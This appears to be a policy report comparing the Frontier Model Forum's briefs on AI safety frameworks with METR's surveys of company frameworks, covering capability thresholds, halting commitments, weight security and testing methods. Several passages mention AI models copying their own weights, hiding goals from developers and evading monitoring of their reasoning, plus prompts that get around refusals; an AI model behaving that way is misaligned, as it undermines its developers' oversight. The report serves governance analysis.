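# The Frontier Model Forum's safety framework briefs compared with METR's Common Elements reports

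## Safety frameworks, the Forum and METR up to mid-2024

In a safety framework, an AI company describes how it will look for severe risks in its most advanced models and what it will do when it finds them. The company typically names abilities that would make a model dangerous, says it will test for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has such an ability or comes close. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

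Two organisations have tried to describe what AI companies' safety frameworks have in common. The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an association funded by large AI developers. It publishes issue briefs and technical reports on how the frameworks work. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Between August 2024 and December 2025, it published four editions of a survey that sets passages from the companies' frameworks side by side. "Frontier", which also appears in the companies' own titles for these documents, refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

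### How a framework works

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the 2023 post in which METR set out the idea, still gives the clearest illustration. Someone with enough training in biology could probably already build a dangerous biological weapon and perhaps start a pandemic, but most people lack the expertise. In the example, a company trains a language model that can supply this expertise by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.

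In METR's example, the company must then ensure that users, including its own staff, cannot get the model's help with such a weapon. It might train the model to refuse, monitor what people ask, or restrict who has access. Its information security must also be strong enough to stop thieves from getting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The safeguards against misuse depend on this security, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model where the company cannot monitor it.

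If the company cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and develops no further models with such abilities until its security is sufficient. A company that can do both may continue to offer the model. METR wanted to allow this because the same knowledge of biology would probably help medical research.

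A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers these measures. A halting commitment is a promise to hold a model back or stop developing it.

METR's other example was autonomy, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Security for such a model has to protect the weights from thieves and from the model itself, which might try to move them. For more distant capabilities, such as automating AI research so fast that human extinction became a realistic possibility, METR thought a framework might have to commit the company to an indefinite pause.

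Safety frameworks depend on their capability tests. A threshold protects nobody if the evaluation misses the ability, and companies will soon resent a threshold that repeatedly triggers false alarms. METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science was very new and that researchers might not manage to build tests that avoid both failures.

### The first three frameworks

METR, which at the time called a safety framework a "responsible scaling policy", wanted each policy to cover five components. *Limits* are the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue. *Protections* are the safeguards the company needs to contain the risk, and *evaluation* is the procedure for catching early warnings. *Response* covers whether the company says it is prepared to pause. *Accountability* covers how outsiders can check that the company keeps its commitments and how the company may change the policy.

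METR argued that such a rule could be acceptable both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only where tests found danger. It also argued that companies could adopt these policies quickly, and that regulators could later borrow whatever had worked.

METR allowed for an exception to address the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. A company that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other remedies, might in some scenarios continue past its own limits, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The provision is candid, but a policy that includes it does not bind a company to stop when competition is fiercest.

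The post originally called such policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, wording that survives in ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* (ARC Evals was METR's name at the time). A month later, after readers worried that METR was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation, METR rewrote the passage to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

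It is slightly less clear who had the idea first than METR's later accounts suggest. METR says in its 2025 survey that it "initially introduced" the concept, but the claim on its *Careers* page that it "helped propose" such policies fits the dates better. METR had been consulting with several parties before it published anything, and its post of 26 September 2023 links to an Anthropic blog post on responsible scaling. Anthropic published its own policy the same month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, describes the first as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

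OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by the time governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024. The excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of the survey, show three rather different constructions on the same plan:

- Anthropic defined a ladder of AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter requirements at each rung.
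- OpenAI graded each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and develop further only those that scored high or below.
- Google DeepMind worked backwards from the main ways in which a model could cause harm to the minimum abilities the model would need, and called these "critical capability levels".

OpenAI's scheme gives a different result from METR's for the biological example. Under OpenAI's scheme, a model would have scored high if it gave anyone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course meaningfully better help in making a known weapon. OpenAI could not have released the model until safeguards lowered its score to medium, but could have continued developing it.

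### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the large American developers, Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

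There are eight commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI governance documents. In plain words, the companies promise to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider how well their safeguards work and, where appropriate, what outside evaluators have found.
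2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models come.
3. Say how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below it, and in the extreme they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
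5. Keep investing in their ability to do the above, and contribute to emerging best practice and standards.
6. Keep to these promises, with internal governance, assigned responsibilities and enough resources.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying them out, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Governments and other trusted parties should get the fuller detail.
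8. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The fourth commitment, on halting, covers development as well as release, but the company itself sets the threshold (with "input from trusted actors"), assesses the remaining risk and decides whether further safeguards could reduce it. Thresholds may be based on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where the company deploys the model, so two companies can both comply while measuring different things. A company could satisfy the eighth commitment by explaining that no outsiders are involved. The text sets no penalty for breaking any of the eight commitments.

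METR and the Forum both welcomed the agreement in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head of research, was pleased that companies would set out "red lines" past which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, praised the commitments for "identifying, assessing and managing risks" and looked forward to turning them into practice. The statements are compatible, but Barnes focused on when a company must stop, while Meserole focused on how it manages risk during development.

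### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, two months before METR's post. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. The Forum still had only these six members in June 2026, when Meserole testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). All six signed the Seoul commitments, but the other fourteen signatories, including xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and all the Chinese companies that signed, are not Forum members.

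Fees from member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum's work. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations, but it has a policy against lobbying. Each member has one representative on the board, usually a senior policy or governance official. Anthropic sends its head of global affairs, and OpenAI sends its head of national security policy. The founders also planned an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current account of its governance, in *Our mission*, lists only the executive director and the board of member representatives.

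Some of the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria overlap with the content of a safety framework. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must disclose guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. Unlike the Seoul text, the criteria do not require a firm to be ready to stop *developing* a model.

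The Forum's briefs draw on specialists at its member firms and on outside advice. The Forum has held bi-monthly working groups on biological risk with biosafety experts from inside and outside its membership, and their discussions fed into three briefs. It described one of these, on how much companies should disclose about their tests, as preliminary thinking across its member firms. Its early work on evaluations drew on expert workshops and interviews, according to Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*.

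The Forum's publications draw on people who run the tests and write the safeguards, and few outsiders could match their knowledge of what is practical. But the companies whose practices the Forum describes also oversee and fund it. A brief probably reflects what six competitors were willing to say together, and it may use only general wording where they disagreed.

By the end of July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list had four issue briefs, on security, evaluation practice, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and measuring the computing power used in training. The Forum did not publish its first brief on what a framework should contain until November 2024, three months after METR's first survey.

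### METR, and what "independent" means

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it was leaving the center, a week before the post on responsible scaling, and took its present name that December. It had already tested GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers.

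METR gets most of its money from donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it bars donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Commitments and yearly revenue are different measures, but METR is clearly at least as well funded as the Forum.

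METR also does not take payment for evaluating models, but it does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter and charge for use. The evaluations listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* give an idea of how much this access matters. METR produced twelve of the fifteen reports in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three produced without company involvement all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's later inspections inside companies depend even more on cooperation.

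METR is independent in that no AI company runs or pays it, but it is not neutral on whether safety frameworks are a good idea. In 2023 it argued that widespread adoption of good frameworks would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and it advised some of the parties considering them. On its *Published company policies* page, METR still offers support to companies exploring a framework and provides example drafts, though it adds that the drafts are illustrative and that listing a company's policy is not an endorsement.

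The access and tokens are a minor concern for the surveys, which METR bases on published documents that anyone can check. METR's earlier role in proposing such frameworks matters more. The headings it used to sort them in August 2024, from security and deployment safeguards to halting conditions and accountability, closely resemble the components it had recommended eleven months earlier. A survey organized this way is good for checking whether companies adopted METR's proposal, but less useful for finding what the proposal left out.

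## August to November 2024: METR's first survey and the Forum's first brief

METR published the first edition of its survey on 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. Most of the companies that had promised a framework there had not yet written one, so METR compared the three it considered detailed enough, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fourth, from the coding-model developer Magic, appears only in a footnote.

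METR found eight elements that the three frameworks had in common:

1. *Covered threat models*: the harms a company is worried about, and the level of ability at which each becomes serious.
2. *Model weight security*: how well the company must protect the weights from theft as its models become more capable.
3. *Model deployment mitigations*: safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its output.
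4. *Conditions for halting development and deployment*: what the company will stop doing if its safeguards are not ready.
5. *Full capability elicitation*: testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do.
6. *Timing and frequency of evaluations*: when the company tests, and how often.
7. *Accountability*: oversight by boards, outside auditors or the public.
8. *Updating policies over time*: how the company will revise the framework.

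For each element, METR gives a definition, some background and passages copied from the frameworks. It doesn't score the frameworks, but the passages show how much their promises differ in strength. METR defines the accountability element as "exploratory intentions", which is suitably modest. OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its risk scorecard. Anthropic thought external audits should support its measures at a level of capability it had not yet reached. Google DeepMind was still "exploring" when to alert outside bodies.

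The quoted passages only partly support METR's summary of when the frameworks require new tests. METR wrote that all three require them at regular intervals and whenever "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) has grown significantly. Anthropic promised tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). OpenAI promised to test "continually", including after any increase of more than twofold, but the quoted passage has no calendar interval.

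### The November edition

METR updated the survey in November 2024. The eight elements and the three companies stayed the same, and most of the new material came from the policy Anthropic had rewritten in October.

The most important change concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself across servers, run those copies and earn money to pay for them. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of this ability, defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. The October policy made this threshold a "checkpoint". The new excerpts in METR's report show that reaching it would now prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and had since concluded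 that the abilities it first had in mind did not need the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also set a threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or by making the company's models improve dramatically faster. This threshold supplied evidence missing from METR's August report, which had listed automated AI research among the dangers that all three frameworks covered but quoted only OpenAI and Google DeepMind on it.

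Other new excerpts show Anthropic becoming more specific and, in places, less strict. It now allowed six months of fine-tuning progress, rather than three, to build up before a comprehensive assessment. If it could not immediately implement the required safeguards, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, which it expected to be rare. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would not assess how well they had worked.

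METR also broadened its definition of accountability, which in August covered almost only external oversight. The November text adds internal governance, with excerpts on Anthropic's anonymous channel for staff to report breaches and OpenAI's yearly safety drills.

### The Forum's five components

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* dates the Forum's first brief on what belongs in a framework, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, to 8 November 2024. METR's survey described what three companies had written, while this brief proposed what any company should write. The Forum drew on the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and called the result a "preliminary consensus among member firms". It acknowledged that other approaches might also satisfy the commitments.

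The Forum proposed five components, and in its footnotes it tied them to all eight Seoul commitments. METR had quoted only the first four, which deal with assessing risks, setting thresholds, applying safeguards and halting. The two lists nonetheless match closely:

| The Forum's component | Seoul commitments the Forum cites | METR's elements |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 1 | Covered threat models |
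| Capability and risk thresholds | 2 | Covered threat models (METR's definition includes thresholds) |
| Capability and risk assessments | 1, 2 | Full capability elicitation (largely missing from the brief); timing and frequency of evaluations |
| Risk mitigation | 3, 4, 5 | Model weight security; model deployment mitigations; conditions for halting development and deployment |
| Risk governance | 6, 7, 8 | Accountability; updating policies over time |

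The Forum treats thresholds as a separate component and asks more of companies here than METR does. It says a company should explain why it chose its thresholds and, "as appropriate", disclose what input it had from outside experts or from others such as its home government. None of METR's eight elements covers this, although some of its excerpts include such reasoning. Google DeepMind, for instance, explained that non-experts lack the knowledge needed to carry out many biological attacks, and that a model could supply it. A published rationale is useful because outsiders can dispute it much more easily than a bare threshold.

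The Forum called capability thresholds current best practice. Like the Seoul text, it allowed other kinds of threshold, noting that a company might instead estimate how likely a particular harm is or how severe it would be.

The Forum's brief gives much less attention to the security of model weights than METR's survey does. METR made weight security a separate element because the other safeguards depend on it, and because a dangerous model could be stolen even before its release. The excerpts in the survey set out fairly concrete plans, such as Google DeepMind's five levels of security, the highest of which keeps the weights out of reach of nearly all staff. The Forum's brief lists protection against theft as one example of a safeguard that a framework "may include". The Forum had already published a separate brief on security, so the short mention doesn't necessarily mean that its members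 thought the subject was minor. But a company using the brief's components as a checklist could miss how much the other safeguards depend on securing the weights.

Elicitation is a bigger omission. METR warned that a test can badly underestimate a model if the testers do not try hard to bring out its abilities. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may look harmless until somebody finds a prompt that gets around the refusals. Testers can train the refusals out. They can also train the model on the task, write better prompts, or give it tools such as web search and code execution. OpenAI said it would test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with no safeguards in place, to see the "worst known case".

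The Forum did not discuss any of these methods. It asked companies to describe how they planned to approach evaluations and referred readers to its earlier brief on evaluations. In its summary table, the Forum does call for "pre-mitigation" assessments, which test the model before safeguards are added and so should prevent refusals from hiding an ability. The table does not address a model that fails because the testers gave it poor prompts or no tools, so a company could follow the whole list and still pass a dangerous model after a weak test.

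### Two accounts of the same documents

The close match is weak evidence that either list is right, because the two lists are not independent. The Frontier Model Forum referred readers to METR's survey for examples of how frameworks handle risk identification and the other components, and cited METR's 2023 post for early thinking. METR had cited the Forum's briefs on red teaming and on measuring training compute. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the companies' documents, also lists the Forum's brief as a resource.

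METR and the Forum were also reading the same few frameworks. METR compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all founding members of the Forum. The Forum's brief suggested that a company might reassess risks after every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had chosen the same multiples, but applied them to effective compute. The difference matters in practice because a company can estimate an increase in effective compute, whereas it is not obvious what a fourfold increase in capabilities would be.

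Neither list is a judgement of the frameworks' quality. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites both METR and the Forum in describing the frameworks, then collects other researchers' criticisms. One was that readers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Another was that the frameworks had no clear mechanism for regular updates. METR had listed updating as an element all three frameworks shared. This was accurate in that all three companies said they would revise their frameworks, but a company can include an element without saying much about when or how it will act on it.

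### Whether autonomy belonged on the list

The two accounts differ most over which dangers a framework should cover. The Frontier Model Forum named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. It wrote that other dangers "may emerge", "such as systems with increasingly autonomous capabilities", but that there was "not broad consensus yet" about what they might or should be. METR had reported in August that all three frameworks covered autonomous replication and automated AI research as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

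METR quoted specific thresholds from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind set its autonomy threshold at a model that could independently acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. It set another at a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenAI would rate a model's risk "critical" if the model could survive and replicate profitably with minimal human instruction, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. METR also noted that a ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, signed by the European Union, the United States and 26 other countries, discussed autonomous replication among the severe risks.

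Magic's framework, which the Forum cited in its first footnote, covered both dangers too. The passage that METR's March 2025 edition reproduces lists cyberattacks, AI research and autonomous replication as threats of concern, but includes biological weapons only "potentially".

In 2024, neither METR nor the Forum mentioned a fifth framework, which the South Korean internet company NAVER had announced on 17 June, ten weeks before METR's survey. NAVER (2024) divided its concerns into misuse and "loss of control", which it defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The framework is short and does not define the abilities that would count as dangerous, so METR may have thought it too thin to include.

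All five published frameworks dealt with autonomy in some form. Anthropic still had no threshold for cyberattacks in March 2025, when METR reported that the company was treating them as a possible future addition. If consensus is judged by what companies had published, the brief had at least as much reason to include autonomy as cyberattacks.

The Forum gave no reason for its view, but its membership may explain it. Three of its six members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had not yet published frameworks. METR could count only published frameworks, whereas a consensus of the Forum's members had to include companies still deciding what to commit to. Their later choices weakly support this explanation. The March 2025 edition shows that Meta's framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Amazon's and Microsoft's both included automated AI research.

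The companies that had published frameworks did not fully agree either. Google DeepMind described autonomy as a risk of misuse by bad actors exploiting a capable model. Anthropic expected that a model able to automate AI research would need a strong argument about the risk of its pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had also downgraded its replication threshold less than a month before the Forum's brief appeared. "Not broad consensus" fairly describes opinion on how to handle autonomy, but it obscures the fact that some companies were already covering it, and "may emerge" could leave a reader thinking that none were.

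This affects the rest of the brief, because its example safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing or misusing a model. They would do little about a model that tries to copy its own weights or speeds up research faster than its developers can supervise it.

### The claim about halting

The Frontier Model Forum wrote that companies commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" if a model exceeds their threshold and they lack effective safeguards for it. It said this commitment is "present in all existing safety frameworks". It quoted no framework in support, but only five had been published, so the claim is easy to check.

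OpenAI's commitment was the plainest. Its limits on risk scores applied to both release and further development, except for work that made a model safer. Anthropic's October policy also covered both, after the interim measures. Anthropic would withdraw a released model and pause training of a new model that was at least as capable as one it could not yet secure. If Google DeepMind's safeguards were not ready in time, it would put deployment or development on hold, but it could instead "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests to give earlier warning.

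In its March 2025 edition, METR counted Magic and NAVER as each covering only half of the commitment. It credited Magic with conditions for halting development but not deployment, which is slightly odd because in August 2024 it had noted Magic's promise not to deploy coding models before testing them and adding safeguards. NAVER would not release a system until it had reduced the risks, but it did not promise to stop development.

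The Forum's statement is true if a framework only has to promise to hold back either development or deployment, and the Forum's summary table uses the word "or". If a framework has to provide for both, the statement was already false in November 2024. The difference matters most for a model whose weights the company cannot protect. NAVER could keep its promise by not releasing such a model, but continue training it even though it could be stolen.

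## February to June 2025: twelve frameworks counted and the Forum's work on thresholds

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the French summit of February 2025, and by March enough frameworks were available for METR's new edition to cover twelve companies instead of three. It adds Magic and NAVER, which METR had left out of its earlier comparison, and seven newcomers: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung in a footnote but does not include them in the twelve.

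METR now listed halting deployment and halting development separately, which raised the number of elements from eight to nine. It noted that a model could be stolen while training continues, and that developers can detect and address some dangers only during training, such as a model that appears to share their objectives while secretly pursuing its own. METR also renamed its first element from "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds". Naming a danger isn't enough to count under this element, so NAVER, which set no capability thresholds, isn't included.

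In 2024 METR listed the elements that three frameworks had in common, so all three had every element by definition. In March 2025 it checked nine more frameworks against the same list. METR gives the totals and the names, but the split by Forum membership below was calculated for this report.

| METR's element | All 12 companies | 6 Forum members | 6 other companies | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
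| Updating policies over time | 12 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 6 | 5 | NAVER |
| Model deployment mitigations | 11 | 6 | 5 | Cohere |
| Accountability | 10 | 6 | 4 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 | 3 | NAVER, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 5 | 4 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 6 | 2 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
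| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 5 | 2 | Amazon, NAVER, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 6 | 1 | Magic, NAVER, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Total entries | 84 of 108 | 52 of 54 | 32 of 54 | |

METR still did not grade the promises, so a vague one earns the same entry as a firm one.

### Forum members and other companies

The Forum's members have 96% of the possible entries and the other companies have 59%. The members' two missing entries are a condition for halting development (Amazon) and a schedule for evaluations (Meta). Among the other companies, G42 has all nine elements, and the remaining five together have 23 of 45 possible entries, about half.

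Part of this gap comes from how METR built its list. It took the elements from the frameworks of three Forum members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (which belongs through its parent), so those three were bound to score 27 out of 27. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose frameworks METR had not used, still score 25 out of 27, so the members do resemble one another more than the other companies resemble them.

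It is harder to say why. The Forum requires members to show that their safety reviews may delay or suspend a deployment, and it had already told them what a framework should contain. Its members are also large developers with models at or near the frontier, whereas METR notes that Magic and G42 had put off their full evaluations until their models came closer to it. Cohere wrote its framework mainly about risks to its business customers. METR also had some influence, as Amazon thanks it for feedback on the framework that METR then included in its count.

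In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum introduced a series of technical reports by listing the same twelve frameworks, which it said demonstrated "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". It saw this consensus in the frameworks' high-level structure and acknowledged "significant variation" in how companies implemented them, citing METR's survey among others. That description fits the frameworks of the Forum's six members well, but it fits the other six much less well because they differ in structure too. NAVER, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, which the Forum's own outline of a framework includes as a core element.

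### The halting claim with twelve frameworks

In November 2024 the Forum had said that all existing frameworks included a commitment to restrict development and deployment. With five frameworks, this was true if a commitment to restrict either one was enough. By the time there were twelve, at least one framework had neither commitment.

METR counts nine companies that promise to halt development, deployment or both. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 promise both. Amazon and NAVER promise to halt only deployment, and Magic only development. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia promise neither, although all three had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI wrote that it intended to put adequate safeguards into Grok before general release, but METR did not count this as a condition for holding the model back.

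The claim holds up better among the Forum's members. All six promise to halt deployment, and only Amazon is missing from the list of those that promise to halt development. When the companies signed up in Seoul, they pledged not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, and Amazon said it was "proud to endorse" the commitments (AWSInsider, 2024). In its framework, Amazon refers to that endorsement but promises only that it "will not deploy" such a model.

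Most of Amazon's promises concern public release, and this limitation matters most for one of its thresholds. Amazon would consider a model critical if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. A company could use such a model for research in its own laboratories without ever releasing it.

By June 2025 the Forum had adopted more careful wording. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that frameworks "typically" set thresholds at which a company "may" pause deployment or further development. This claim is easier to defend than the November one, but readers learn less from it about what any company has promised.

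### Four kinds of threshold

METR records whether a company has thresholds. The Forum was more interested in what they should measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from 7 February 2025, compares four kinds:

- *Compute thresholds* apply to any model whose training took more than a stated amount of computing power. They are easy to measure, and so far more computing power has gone with greater ability. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it. A compute threshold may therefore miss a small dangerous model and swamp evaluators with large harmless ones. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.
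- *Risk thresholds* limit the estimated harm itself, usually as a probability and a size, such as a number of deaths. They have the most direct link to what society wants to avoid. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such record, and somebody would also have to settle how much risk is acceptable.
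- *Capability thresholds* name an ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. They say more about danger than computing power does, and testers can measure an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk. Their weakness is that they leave out how people will actually use the model after its release.
- *Outcome thresholds* start from a harm that the company wants to prevent and the scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause it. Testers then check whether the model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. This takes account of abilities with both good and bad uses, but it depends on the company having thought of the right scenarios.

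The Forum said capability thresholds were the most common kind and called them an "effective compromise" between measuring computing power and estimating risk. It also considered outcome thresholds promising, and its only example of them was Meta's approach, which was then four days old.

Meta will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios, if it cannot reduce the risk. A model that helps significantly without enabling a whole scenario is "high" risk, and Meta will not release it. METR counts this scheme under "capability thresholds", along with Anthropic's and Amazon's. The heading is reasonable, since Meta does test abilities, but Meta's scheme differs in that the word "uniquely" makes its decision depend partly on what other tools can do.

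### How companies test for dangerous abilities

The Frontier Model Forum said very little about elicitation in November 2024. Its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from 22 April 2025, adds most of what was missing and describes three ways to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores on standard tests with those of a model the company has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse in biology, for example, the company may conclude that it is no more dangerous. The comparison takes only days. G42, which is not a Forum member, similarly presumes in its framework that a model is below the threshold if it scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below it. The method depends on the earlier judgement being correct, and the Forum warns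 that test scores become a less reliable guide as models approach a threshold.

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has a particular skill that experts believe attackers need but lack. If novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. The test can take a couple of weeks. But the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, and a model that fails the test might still help an attacker in some other way. Two models with different weaknesses might also succeed together even if each would fail alone.

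In a threat simulation, testers have people attempt a safe version of the main steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The Forum considers this the most realistic method, but it is too expensive to use on every model. A trial that finds no effect may simply have had too few participants to detect one.

The Forum now recommends bringing out a model's full abilities in these tests with much the same methods METR described in 2024, such as training out refusals and providing tools. It lists METR's elicitation guidelines among its sources, so the similarity partly reflects METR's influence.

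The Forum also discusses two practical problems that METR's survey barely covers. The first is how much effort a company should put into testing a model. The Forum says it should match what a realistic attacker could manage, which may mean removing the model's safety training altogether if the attacker is sophisticated. The second is that people keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the Forum says a company should leave a margin for improvement or treat its results as valid for a limited time.

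METR has the advantage of naming companies. The Forum says its report mainly reflects members' practices, but offers a "field-wide perspective" and does not describe any single organisation, so readers don't learn which companies "some developers" refers to. METR finds a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks, and its excerpts show how much detail each company gives. Microsoft says it will fine-tune the model, improve its prompts and connect it to whatever tools help most. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of what a model can do, but its framework does not mention removing refusals or training the model on the task. The Forum uses Amazon's phrase and explains what such an evaluation should involve, but this explanation isn't evidence that Amazon does all of it.

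### Autonomy and the new consensus

The Forum changed its position on autonomy risks within eight months. In November 2024 it saw no broad consensus on including them. Its February 2025 brief listed only CBRN and cyber risks as typical subjects of a framework, and in April the Forum added "some categories of advanced autonomous behavior". By 18 June it saw consensus emerging on all three domains.

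It also explained what makes a risk suitable for a safety framework. The model must add to what people can already do with existing tools. The possible harm must be severe and large, such as tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must be a credible route to that harm, even if it is unlikely, and the damage must be sudden or hard to reverse. The Forum said a model might also meet the first condition by creating a new kind of risk. This matters for autonomy because existing tools, such as search engines, provide no baseline for judging a system that pursues its own objectives.

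The Forum wrote that its members' frameworks "all include risks in two or more" of the three domains. It could not have said that they all covered all three. METR's table of threat models shows that Meta had nothing for autonomy and Anthropic still had no threshold for cyberattacks. The other four members covered all three domains, so autonomy and cyberattacks were each covered by five of the six members.

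Meta treats automated AI research as an "enabling capability" that might make a model better at other things, and says it takes this into account when testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks. But no level of autonomy would by itself lead Meta to add safeguards or stop.

Across all twelve companies the support is weaker. Eight list some form of autonomy or loss of control; Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia do not. The eight also mean different things by it. METR's survey makes these differences easier to see because it separates automated research, self-replication and deceptive alignment (a model hiding objectives that conflict with its developers'), while the Forum puts both rapid self-improvement and conflict with human intentions under "advanced autonomous behavior". Amazon's concern is that automated research would speed up the development of models that are dangerous in other ways.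 Google DeepMind has a separate threshold, with no equivalent in Amazon's framework, for a model aware enough of its situation and stealthy enough that the company could not rule out the model undermining human control. Google DeepMind would respond by monitoring the model's written reasoning, and was still researching what to do about a model that could evade the monitor.

### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

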